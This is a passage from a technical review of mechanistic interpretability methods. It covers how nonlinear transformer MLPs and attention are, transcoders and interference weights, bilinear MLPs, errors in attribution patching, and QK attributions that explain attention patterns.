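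The TopK rule may cause some of these jumps, in which case part of the measured nonlinearity comes from the SAE. When an output feature slips from 32nd to 33rd place, its value drops abruptly from positive to zero, even if the MLP's output changes smoothly.

The percentages also look better than they should, because a pair with no interaction counts as linear. Training with the penalty pushes most entries of J toward zero, so a randomly chosen pair probably barely interacts, and it is easy to predict correctly that nothing will happen. To trace a computation, we need to know how many of the strong interactions are linear, and neither 88% nor 97.7% measures that. Each token has 1,024 active pairs, so 2.5% of them is about 25 pairs per token with a large effect that the derivative doesn't show. Those could be a sizable share of the connections worth knowing about.

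The curves are straight partly because of the features used. Farnik and colleagues found noticeably more linear curves with Jacobian SAEs than with ordinary ones, so the result describes the MLP in terms of features trained to make its Jacobian sparse. They also tested only pairs in which both features were active on the same token, so the test can't show one feature switching another on.

Most importantly, only one input changes at a time. The slope of each line depends on D, which depends on everything else in the input, so the same pair of features may give a straight line with a different slope on another token. A single matrix needs the slope to be the same everywhere, which can explain why it fit many whole MLPs poorly even though the response curves are nearly straight.

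### Replacing the MLP with thresholds

Another way to trace features through an MLP is to replace it with a network whose connections are easier to read. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, took up an idea that two earlier groups had suggested but not explored, and trained transcoders for GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. A transcoder computes

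z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

where x is the input to the MLP and z is a long list of feature activations. This is the same form as an SAE, but an SAE learns to rebuild x, whereas a transcoder learns to produce the MLP's output. Its training objective is

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes error, and the second, the sum of the activations multiplied by a constant λ, keeps most features off. (Later transcoders often use TopK or a JumpReLU in place of the ReLU.)

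Each feature i has an encoder vector e_i, its row of W_enc, and a decoder vector d_i, its column of W_dec. The encoder vector determines what switches the feature on, and the decoder vector is what the feature adds to the residual stream. A transcoder in a later layer reads the same stream, so feature i contributes

z_i (d_i · e_j)

to the pre-activation of a later feature j. The activation z_i depends on the prompt. The dot product d_i · e_j does not, and a researcher can compute it once from the weights. With SAEs on either side of an MLP there is no such fixed number, because the corresponding quantity is an entry of J, which changes with D.

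Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions. Feature i has decoder vector (0.5, 1, 0), feature k has decoder vector (1, 0, 1), and the later feature j has encoder vector (2, 1, −1) and a bias of −3. The fixed weight from i to j is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2, and the weight from k to j is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1.

| Activation of i | Activation of k | Pre-activation of j | Activation of j |
|---|---|---|---|
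| 1 | 2 | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 + 2 − 3 = 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 + 0 − 3 = −1 | 0 |

Compared with the first row, raising i by 1 raises j by 2, as the weight predicts. Removing i lowers j by only 1, because j can't fall below zero. In the last row k is off, and the same activation of i has no effect. The pre-activation is linear in every row, but the next layer receives the activation, which is not linear. The nonlinearity is now in j's threshold, and a path through several features crosses a threshold at each one. This is still an improvement on the original MLP, because each feature has only one threshold, whereas a single feature in the original may act through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

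The dot product also measures only the direct effect of feature i on feature j. Feature i can affect j indirectly through the transcoders of the layers in between, or through attention. The weight that applies on a given prompt is the fixed weight divided by that prompt's normalization denominator.

#### Reading a feature without running the model

Dunefsky and colleagues explain the appeal of fixed weights with an imaginary case. Suppose an experiment on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. From that prompt alone, a researcher can't tell whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the later feature stays off on some prompts where the surname feature is active. With a transcoder, the researcher can answer much of the first question by comparing two dot products. The second is harder because it depends on the threshold and on whatever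 else is active.

They then used the same kind of calculation to find a real surname feature. They multiplied the encoder vector of a feature in GPT-2 small's first layer by the starting vector of every token in the vocabulary. Each product measures how strongly that token would directly activate the feature. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues describe these as parts of European surnames, mainly Polish ones, and take them as a sign that the feature generally fires on Polish surnames. ("Oglu" is a Turkish ending and "chenko" a Ukrainian one, so the feature may be broader than its label.) The calculation did not require any text on which the feature was active. However, a first-layer feature is an easy case because few steps separate it from the tokens.

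### Fixed weights that never do anything

Some of the fixed weights are interference weights, which are meaningless connections that arise because there are more features than dimensions. Suppose feature i in the example responds to surnames and feature j responds to a construction in computer code. If they are never active on the same text, the weight of 2 between them never contributes to anything, but it would still appear twice as strong as the weight from k in a table of weights.

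*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies such weights in small networks where the right answer is known in advance. One network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then has to recover the value of each. Ideally, each feature would have a positive connection to itself and none to the others. But 100 directions in 20 dimensions can't all be perpendicular, so the trained network also has many interference weights connecting different features. In a second network trained from a different random start, the real weights are again positive, but the interference weights are unrelated to those in the first.

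In that network, real weights are mostly larger than interference weights, so a cutoff would separate them fairly well. A cutoff would not work in a second network, where 128 features pass through 16 dimensions and the true connections are more varied, because the two kinds of weight overlap in size. When the sizes overlap, dropping all the small weights removes some real connections and leaves some false ones. Olah had seen the same overlap in earlier work on a real one-layer language model, in the weights of a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text.

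A more principled criterion is to call a weight real if removing it increases the model's loss. Olah and colleagues point out that this requires testing every pair of features, and ten million features form about 100 trillion pairs. They therefore tried four proxies that need less computation. One is the size of the weight, and the other three also use activations on text, for example to measure the weight's average contribution. The results looked promising on toy models, though the researchers ask readers to treat the whole note like preliminary results shared by a colleague at a lab meeting.

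If the better proxies turn out to need activations, researchers will not be able to read the weights once for all prompts in the simple way the dot product suggests. The weights stay the same across prompts, but a researcher would have to run many prompts to learn which weights matter. Attribution graphs avoid this problem by considering only the features active on one prompt, and Olah and colleagues give this as the main reason for studying them. However, each graph explains only one prompt.

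Interference weights are still real connections in the model, and they can affect its behavior on unusual inputs. One hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail.

### Whether a transcoder computes what the MLP computes

All these fixed weights belong to the transcoder. They are informative about the original model only if the transcoder matches how the MLP's outputs change with its input, as well as the outputs themselves, and the training objective covers only the outputs. A transcoder could in principle match the MLP's outputs closely but respond differently to small changes in the input, just as a staircase with very small steps can stay close to a sloping line even though every step is flat.

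Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters. They found that many features closely copy single neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

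Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but fire far more often than other features. With the looser cutoff of 0.6, they made up 5.9% of the features at a layer two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B and accounted for 57.9% of all feature activations. In Gemma 3 27B, the shares were 37.1% and 82.8%. With a cutoff of 0.7, averaged over the second half of each model's layers, neuron features made up between 14% and 59% of active features, depending on the transcoder. They are usually less common in early layers.

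#### Agreement between the two Jacobians

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the transcoder's responses with the MLP's by computing both Jacobians on the same tokens and taking their cosine similarity, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers. The transcoder's Jacobian is the sum of the matrices d_i e_iᵀ for all active features. Each of these matrices takes the component along the feature's encoder vector e_i and writes it along the decoder vector d_i.

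At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. It was the same with only the neuron features and about 0.05 with only the other features. The square of a cosine similarity is the share of one vector's squared norm that lies along the other, so even with the best scaling, the transcoder's Jacobian captures only about 9% of the squared norm of the MLP's.

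Some of this gap is inevitable, because only about 47 of the transcoder's features are active on a typical token, and a sum of 47 such simple matrices can't reproduce a Jacobian that combines the effects of 10,240 neurons. But keeping the same number of the MLP's strongest neurons gave a similarity 0.1 to 0.2 higher in the late layers, so a better match is possible with equally few units. The neurons do have an advantage in this comparison, because their contributions are terms of the sum that makes up the MLP's Jacobian.

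A poor match between Jacobians suggests that the transcoder may mispredict the effects of small changes. It doesn't prove that the transcoder mispredicts the effects of large ones, such as removing a whole feature. The staircase has the wrong slope everywhere but still predicts long moves along the line quite well. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that they tested only first derivatives, not interventions.

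#### Stability across training runs

If a transcoder's features were the natural parts of an MLP, retraining it should yield the same features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting weights, and counted the features that had a close match in the other run. In a TopK transcoder with about a million features, only 22,000 (roughly 2%) had a close match. That count is close to 20,480, the number of neurons in the layer if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

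They conclude that most of the features a transcoder reliably learns are neuron features. But this depends on the training method. With about 262,000 features, their three setups gave these counts:

| Transcoder | Neuron features | Features that recur in a second run |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, main training code | 14,000 | 21,000 |
| TopK, second training code | 14,000 | 28,000 |
| JumpReLU, second training code | 13,000 | 67,000 |

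In the JumpReLU transcoder, at least 54,000 features recur without matching a neuron, which Shabalin and Piotrowski report but don't explain. These features are hard to reconcile with their abstract's claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP. Training may also explain some of the TopK features' instability. Those that didn't match a neuron ended up with a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to their random starting directions, which suggests that many had barely learned anything.

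When features change between training runs, the dot products between them change too. A weight that is the same for every prompt in one transcoder may have no counterpart in another that approximates the same MLP equally well.

#### Reconstruction and replacement

Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the MLP's strongest neurons for each token and trained a matrix to correct their combined output. These corrected neurons copied the MLP's output much less accurately than a transcoder did, as measured by the share of output variance left unexplained. But when each was substituted for the MLP in the running model, the corrected neurons changed the model's predicted probabilities less than the transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence.

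So some of what a transcoder captures makes its output more accurate without making the model's predictions more faithful. The comparison slightly favors the correcting matrix, which was trained partly on the KL divergence itself, while the standard transcoder objective includes only reconstruction and sparsity. Still, the result agrees with the perplexity results for whole-MLP matrices, where the size of an error was also a poor guide to how much it raised perplexity.

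A study of addition in Llama-3.1-8B gives more direct evidence that neuron features matter. Earlier work had traced the calculation to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found neuron features for these neurons in three transcoders. Ablating the features' contributions cut the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, and no other features that wrote to the same part of the residual stream had a strong effect.

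Transcoder features detect specific word combinations better than neurons do. For 1,500 two-word phrases such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the single unit in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best detected each phrase. The text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with 0% for neurons. Recognizing such a phrase is nonlinear because neither word is enough without the other, and a transcoder can do it with one encoder vector and one threshold. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are unsure whether the model itself treats the phrase as a unit.

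### Gated neurons work almost like products

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. If transcoders repeatedly recover neurons, the form of the neurons' nonlinearity matters, and in most recent open models it is quite different from a threshold.

A neuron in a gated MLP computes

a = σ(g) u

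where g and u are the dot products of the input with two different vectors, w_gate and w_up, and σ is a smooth function such as GELU or SiLU. For large positive g these functions nearly return their input. SiLU turns 1 into 0.73 but 5 into 4.97. When the gate is well open, then, the neuron's activation is close to the plain product gu. Mathematicians call such a function bilinear, meaning that it is linear in g if u stays fixed and linear in u if g stays fixed.

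One can rewrite the product as a difference of two squares:

gu = ((g + u)/2)² − ((g − u)/2)²

If g and u are about equal, the second square nearly vanishes, and the neuron responds to the direction w_gate + w_up. If g is positive and u is close to −g, the first square nearly vanishes, and the neuron responds to w_up − w_gate with a negative activation. Shabalin and Piotrowski get the same directions from the gradient, and therefore treat each neuron as two features, one for each sign of its activation. They checked 300 neurons in three layers of Gemma 3 4B, and at high activations the average direction roughly matched the prediction.

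This also shows what a transcoder has to leave out when it copies a gated neuron. If t is (g + u)/2, the neuron's activation is about t². A ReLU feature that matches the neuron's value and slope at t = 1 computes 2t − 1 and switches on at t = 0.5, where the neuron's activation is already 0.25. At t = 2, the neuron's activation is 4 and the feature's is only 3. The straight line approximates the neuron well over a limited range, and a researcher who doubles or removes the feature may well leave that range.

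#### How much of the MLP works this way

The argument holds only for strong activations, but these matter most, according to Tigges and colleagues. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many small MLPs. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those MLPs to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

Other models are less sparse. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9%. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. If a model needs a fifth or more of its neurons on every token, many of them may have gates that are only partly open, where the product is a worse approximation. None of these experiments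 measured how good the approximation is across all the neurons that matter.

A neuron then writes its result to the residual stream linearly, by adding one fixed vector multiplied by its activation. The neuron may combine its inputs in a complicated way, but that affects only its activation, a single number. Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. For instance, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. In the first part of their study, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

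These products are consistent with Whipp's finding that adding sixteen product terms to a matrix barely improved its fit, even for gated MLPs. A gated MLP has a separate product for each of its thousands of neurons, and sixteen terms can't represent them all.

### MLPs with exact pairwise interactions

Removing σ makes the product exact and gives a bilinear MLP, in which each neuron computes (w · x)(v · x) for two weight vectors w and v. Multiplying this out gives a sum over all pairs of input dimensions, with a fixed coefficient for each pair. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2024) shows how to read the MLP's interactions from its weights.

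The same holds for features. Suppose an SAE before the layer writes the input as a sum of feature directions with activations z_b. The pre-activation of a feature in an SAE after the layer is then

Σ_b Σ_c B_bc z_b z_c

apart from constants and the SAE's reconstruction error. The coefficients B_bc form the interaction matrix of that output feature. They come from the weights of the layer and the two SAEs and are the same for every prompt. With 32 active input features there are 528 terms, one for each pair and one for each feature with itself, compared with more than four billion on/off combinations to test if the features could interact in arbitrary ways.

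In a bilinear MLP layer, features do not act linearly on one another, because the effect of each depends on how strongly the others are active. If the layer has no biases, its output has no purely linear terms at all. A researcher can still read every interaction from the fixed weights, because each one involves at most two features. Linearity is therefore sufficient for this kind of reading but not necessary.

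#### A circuit for "not"

Pearce and colleagues illustrate this with a feature in a six-layer model trained on simple children's stories. The feature is active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to come next. Its interaction matrix has large positive entries between input features for negation and input features that make negative words such as "bad" more likely. The entries within each group are negligible. So each kind of input has little effect alone, but together they change the prediction from "bad" to "good".

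This is nearly a pure product, as the matrix's eigenvalues show. Any interaction matrix can be broken down into perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors. Each contributes the square of the input along that direction, multiplied by its eigenvalue. By the difference of squares above, a pure product has two eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign. The feature's matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone adds about equally to both squares, so the positive and negative terms cancel. When a negation feature is also present, the positive term is larger.

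Pearce and colleagues say they picked this circuit because it was clear. An approximation using only its two main eigenvectors correlates at 0.66 with the feature's true activation, and at 0.76 for large activations. They also tested output features more broadly in three bilinear transformers with up to 16 layers. For most features, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75 on the tokens where the feature was active. They left out inactive tokens, where correlations are generally lower, so these figures reflect how strongly a feature fires more than when it fires. They also warn that an eigenvector need not correspond to a single concept.

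#### What it would take to use them

Bilinear MLPs perform almost as well as ordinary ones. Pearce and colleagues found that they reached the same loss for the same training time and a marginally worse loss for the same amount of data. An existing model would need retraining, but perhaps not from scratch. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) reports that fine-tuning can convert a language model from SiLU to bilinear layers, with the loss expected of a model that was bilinear from the start.

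The exact formula covers one layer at a time. A second bilinear layer multiplies the first layer's products together, which creates interactions among up to four features, and a third creates interactions among up to eight. A transformer also has attention between one MLP and the next, which multiplies features at one token position by features at another.

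## Attention is linear only once its pattern is fixed

A feature at one token position can affect a feature at another position only through attention. Whether that effect is linear depends almost entirely on whether a researcher lets the attention pattern change.

### One head, written out in features

Take a single attention head, and suppose an SAE has written the residual stream at each position as a sum of feature directions. Let s_jm be the strength of feature m at position j, and d_m its direction. If a later feature at position i has the encoder vector e, feature m contributes

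a_ij · s_jm · (d_m W_OV · e)

to its pre-activation through this head. The part in brackets is the same for every prompt. If a researcher also holds the attention weight a_ij fixed, doubling s_jm doubles the contribution, and the contributions of different features and positions simply add up.

In the running model, a_ij changes with the text. Written out in features, the score behind it is

S_ij = Σ_m Σ_n s_im s_jn (d_m W_QK d_n)

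where m runs over the features at position i (the query side) and n over the features at position j (the key side). The softmax then gives

a_ij = exp(S_ij) / Σ_k exp(S_ik)

with k running over all positions up to i. (The score formula leaves out the SAE's constant vector and its error, which add further terms.)

| Step | Response to one feature | Do the effects of several features add up? |
|---|---|---|
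| Copying, with the pattern held fixed | straight line | yes |
| Score between two different positions | straight line | only for features on the same side |
| Softmax | S-shaped curve | no |

When a position attends to itself, the same feature contributes to both the query and the key, so the attention score contains the feature's square and is no longer linear in that feature.

A feature at the source position can both raise that position's attention score and supply the content that the head copies. Suppose a feature of strength s adds s to its position's score, and the only other position scores 0. The amount copied is then s/(1 + e^−s), which is 0.73 for s = 1 and 1.76 for s = 2. Doubling the feature therefore multiplies the amount copied by 2.4, whereas it would exactly double the amount if the attention pattern were frozen at s = 1.

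A linear map can still fit some heads well on average. A head that nearly always attends to the preceding token has an almost constant pattern, so one matrix applied to that token's vector describes it well. The fit is poor for heads whose pattern depends on the text's content.

### A saturated softmax

Suppose a head can attend to two positions, which score 10 and 0. The first gets an attention weight of 1/(1 + e^−10), or 0.99995. If we remove a feature that added 12 to the first position's score, that score drops to −2 and the position's weight drops to 0.12.

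The derivative greatly underestimates this fall. The slope of the weight a with respect to its own score is a(1 − a), which is 0.000045 per point here, so the derivative predicts that a 12-point change lowers the weight by 0.0005. The weight actually falls by 0.88, about 1,600 times as much, and the predicted fall is zero if the pattern is frozen.

The lost weight goes to the second position, whose share of the head's attention rises from almost nothing to 88% even though nothing at that position has changed. Because positions compete in the softmax, a feature at one position can control how much the head copies from another.

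Additivity fails just as badly. If two features each contributed 6 points to the score, removing either one would leave a score of 4 and lower the weight by only 0.018. Removing both would lower it by 0.88, about 25 times the sum of the separate effects. Someone who tested the features one at a time would conclude that neither matters much.

The derivative can also overshoot. With equal scores the slope is 0.25 per point, so the derivative predicts that removing 12 points lowers the weight by 3, but the weight starts at 0.5 and can't go below 0.

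### Errors in attribution patching

The same problem affects activation patching, a widely used method for finding the important parts of a model. For example, researchers run the model on a prompt that gives Barcelona as the city and asks for the country. They replace one component's activation with its value from the same prompt about Beijing, and measure how much less likely "Spain" becomes. Each activation they test needs its own run, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

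Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. It multiplies the change in each activation by the derivative of the output with respect to that activation, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total. The estimate is exact if the rest of the model is linear.

Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and found that it missed some components with large effects. In Pythia-12B, many of these were queries and keys, the two vectors whose dot product is the attention score, and patching them changed an attention weight considerably. Saturation would produce such misses, because when only one key changes, its attention weight follows the same S-shaped curve as in the example above.

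The improved method, AtP*, recalculates the softmax exactly for each new query or key and uses derivatives only for the rest of the model. In the example, it would start from the true fall of 0.88. Recalculating the softmax for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes, and it removed most of the misses on the Barcelona prompt.

AtP* also addresses errors from cancellation. Say a component has a direct effect of 10 on the output and an effect of −9 through later layers, for a total of 1. If the estimate of the second effect is −9.9, an error of 10%, the estimated total is only 0.1 and the component looks unimportant. To catch such cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the estimate once per layer, each time blocking the derivatives that pass through that layer, and average the absolute values. These errors tend to depend on the prompt, so the extra step helps less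 when researchers average over many prompts.

Attribution patching is still useful. Even the plain version found the important components with less computation than the other methods Kramár and colleagues tried. They recommend using it as a first filter, then actually patching the top candidates. This second step reveals components whose effects were overestimated, but it misses those whose estimates were too low to make them candidates.

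#### Corrections that look beyond one softmax

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component. They correct it with a second-order term, which takes into account how the derivative itself changes. For a change δ in the activation, the corrected estimate is

gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. If δ is large, they split it into several steps and recalculate both terms at each one.

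For the saturated head, the second derivative is also tiny at a score of 10, so the corrected estimate of the fall in the attention weight is only 0.004. With five steps the estimate is 1.01, which is the right order of magnitude but 15% too high, and a weight can't fall by more than 1.

Zhang and Wang averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model predicts which of two people named in a sentence receives something.

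| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works very well for names in two of the models and hardly at all for facts. The type of corruption can't fully explain this difference. The factual prompts were corrupted with random tokens and the name prompts by swapping names, but random tokens were also used in a number-comparison task, where five steps cut Llama-3.1-8B's error from 19.5% to 6.5%. In theory, enough small steps must give the exact answer, because adding up the slope along the whole path gives the total change. The remaining errors on facts therefore suggest that the output changes very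 abruptly somewhere along the path, or that something besides curvature is causing them.

Zhang and Wang group AtP* with fixes that consider only local curvature, which they found to be nearly uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network. However, they tested local curvature on the activation functions of MLP neurons, and they left AtP* out of their comparison of methods because it works on different units. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the finding about saturated queries and keys. It adds to that finding, because the linear approximation can also fail in the later layers that a head's output passes through, including at the softmaxes of later heads. They also tested GIM, which changes how gradients pass through the softmax. It did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks by their measure, though it was designed for a different one.

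The errors are also systematic. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error in one test. They also found that a component's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt, so averaging over more prompts doesn't remove it. They patched a few prompts exactly and used the average error as a correction, which cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on a factual task. On a single prompt, they had to estimate one shared correction from a small sample of components. This gave at most 26% less error than using the same computation to check the largest estimates.

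One popular correction, *RelP* (2025), makes the linear approximation stricter by replacing the ordinary gradient with propagation rules. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), these rules treat the attention pattern and the normalization scale as constants on the backward pass. The resulting scores measure what heads copy, but leave out any effect a component has by changing where heads attend.

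### Two prompts where the pattern is the answer

Attribution graphs also don't show how attention patterns are computed, because they trace features through a replacement model in which those patterns are frozen. Two examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, show how much this can leave out.

Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features on the earlier token to the output "Sally", which shows that the model predicted "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". This is true but explains very little, because the heads could have copied many other tokens in the prompt.

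The other prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776 as option A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C. Haiku answers B. The graph has an edge from "B" features on the token "B" to the output "B", but it could have had the same kind of edge for C if Haiku had answered C. The graph doesn't show why the heads attended to B, because the attention pattern is one of its inputs.

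Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), several of whom had helped develop attribution graphs, concede in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that the omission makes the graphs useless for many prompts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, still describes attention routing as outside what graphs of the original type explain.

### Explaining the pattern with pairs of features

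Kamath and colleagues fill this gap by expanding the score into the double sum given earlier, whose terms they call QK attributions. There is one term for each pair of a query-side feature and a key-side feature, plus further terms from the constant vectors and the SAE errors. The terms add up exactly to the score, and a researcher can rank them by size to see which pairs of features led a head to attend to a position.

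The expansion is exact without freezing the attention pattern because the score is a sum of products. It does require linearizing the normalization step. Many models also rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on their positions, which makes the coefficients depend on position too.

#### Finding the heads that matter

Explaining a head's attention pattern is useful only if that head carried the connection between the features being studied. When two features are several layers apart, information can travel between them along paths through multiple heads, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a path can go through any one head or skip attention at each layer, so there are 13⁵, or 371,293, possible paths across five layers.

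Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighboring layers, so that an edge can pass through at most one attention step. If the source feature has strength z_s and direction v_s, and the target has strength z_t and direction v_t, the contribution of head h is

z_s · z_t · (v_s W_OV v_t) · a_ij

with that head's own W_OV and attention weight. They call this number the head loading. It is the copying formula again, except that it uses the target's decoder direction and multiplies by the target's strength. The head loading takes the pattern as given, and the QK attributions then account for the scores behind that pattern.

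#### What the two prompts turned out to involve

For "Aunt Sally", a fairly small set of heads carried the connection. Their attention scores came from two kinds of match, one that favored any name and one that favored the names of aunts and uncles. The second works only if the earlier "Sally" token has a feature marking it as an aunt's name. Kamath and colleagues traced that feature to other heads, where features for first names on the query side interact with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side.

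One experiment tested this account on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, chosen for their high loadings. It removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the "Sally" token, but only where those heads compute their attention scores, so the content available for copying stayed the same. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead. This is good evidence because the experiment changed only the part of the computation that attribution graphs freeze.

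They probably needed so many heads because later heads compensate. When one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head may start. Interpretability researchers call this the hydra effect. Fewer than half as many heads were enough to get the same result when the patterns of all the other heads were frozen. Freezing patterns can therefore exaggerate the effect of an intervention as well as hide it, and the combined effect of several heads may not equal the sum of their individual effects.

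In a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", query-side features for "Mary" interacted with key-side features for "the token after Mary", and aunt-name features interacted with each other. The cross terms between these two groups were weak, so the pairs' combined effect amounts to a sum of two separate products. Kamath and colleagues warn that this description still leaves out several other pairs.

On the multiple-choice question, the heads that carried the connection responded to "correct answer" features on the key side. Part of the effect came from the constant term on the query side, so these heads give extra attention to correct answers in any context, and more when other features indicate that a multiple-choice answer is due. Kamath and colleagues tested this mechanism by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and injecting them into A or C, and they report that the experiments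 confirmed it. How the model identifies 1945 as correct is only partly explained, because SAE errors obscure the inputs from the question.

In another example, the fixed-pattern graph is even more misleading. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The features that lead to each answer receive input from similar features on the word "banana", and those inputs don't explain why the answers differ. The difference comes from two groups of attention heads, one that attends to "banana" when the color fits and another that does so when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

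#### Limits of the method

QK attributions explain attention scores, but the attention pattern depends on how the scores at different positions compare. A term that adds 5 to the score at every position can be the largest term without changing any attention weight, because the softmax cancels any amount added equally to all scores. To explain why a head attended to one position, a researcher may have to find out why it didn't attend to the others. Kamath and colleagues have the positive and negative terms for all positions, but they can find the important inhibitory effects only by inspecting the terms manually.

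*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* uses a decomposition that could help with part of this. It splits the query and the key each into a mean and a token-specific part, which divides the score into four parts. The two parts that involve the mean key are the same for every position a token can attend to, so they cancel in the softmax (unless the model adds position to the formula). Only the other two can affect the pattern. In the plotted example, the interactions between individual query and key features were quite sparse, which is encouraging, though the example covers only one head on one text.

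Graphs with SAEs between layers explain attention better but MLPs less well, because they lose the linear MLP steps that transcoders provide. Their edges through MLPs are instead gradients of the original nonlinear layers. These gradients may be hard to interpret or apply only very close to the given prompt. Kamath and colleagues had tried two alternatives, but errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

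### Making attention sparser

Even with these tools, a single edge may depend on dozens of heads. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) changed the model instead of the analysis in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They gave each query-key pair a gate that is either open or shut, then continued training the model to open as few gates as possible while keeping the prediction loss under a limit.

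The retrained GPT-2 was allowed a loss of 3.50, up from the original 3.48, which corresponds to about 2% higher perplexity. It used only 0.22% of its possible attention connections, far fewer than one per query on average. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, with about 4% higher perplexity.

They then drew attribution graphs for the original and the sparse GPT-2 and counted how many components accounted for 90% of an edge's attribution. Averaged over ten graphs, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model accounted for 80% of the connection from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original. The keys of those five heads responded to features for "opposite" and "large". Kamath and colleagues had found that "opposite" features played a similar role in Haiku on a French version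 of the task, but on the query side.

Sparse attention is still nonlinear because its gates depend on query-key products and it keeps the softmax. The attributions again rely on frozen nonlinearities. But researchers have far fewer patterns to explain, and computing the attributions for one graph takes minutes instead of hours. The results show that a retrained GPT-2 can predict text almost as well with a few connections. They aren't evidence that the original model used only those connections.

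#### Replacing attention layers

Other researchers keep the model as it is and train a sparse substitute for its attention layers, much as a transcoder substitutes for an MLP. They do this because heads, like neurons, don't seem to be natural units. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained substitutes whose features could each use a mixture of a layer's attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy.

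That substitute used the original heads' attention patterns. Reproducing the patterns proved much harder. Jermyn and colleagues tried to build them from features that each contribute the product of one query-side number and one key-side number. They struggled to get the normalized squared error down to about 0.25, which leaves roughly a quarter of the variation unexplained, while keeping the number of active features reasonable. Adding more features didn't help. They suspect that such simple products may not be able to describe how patterns form.

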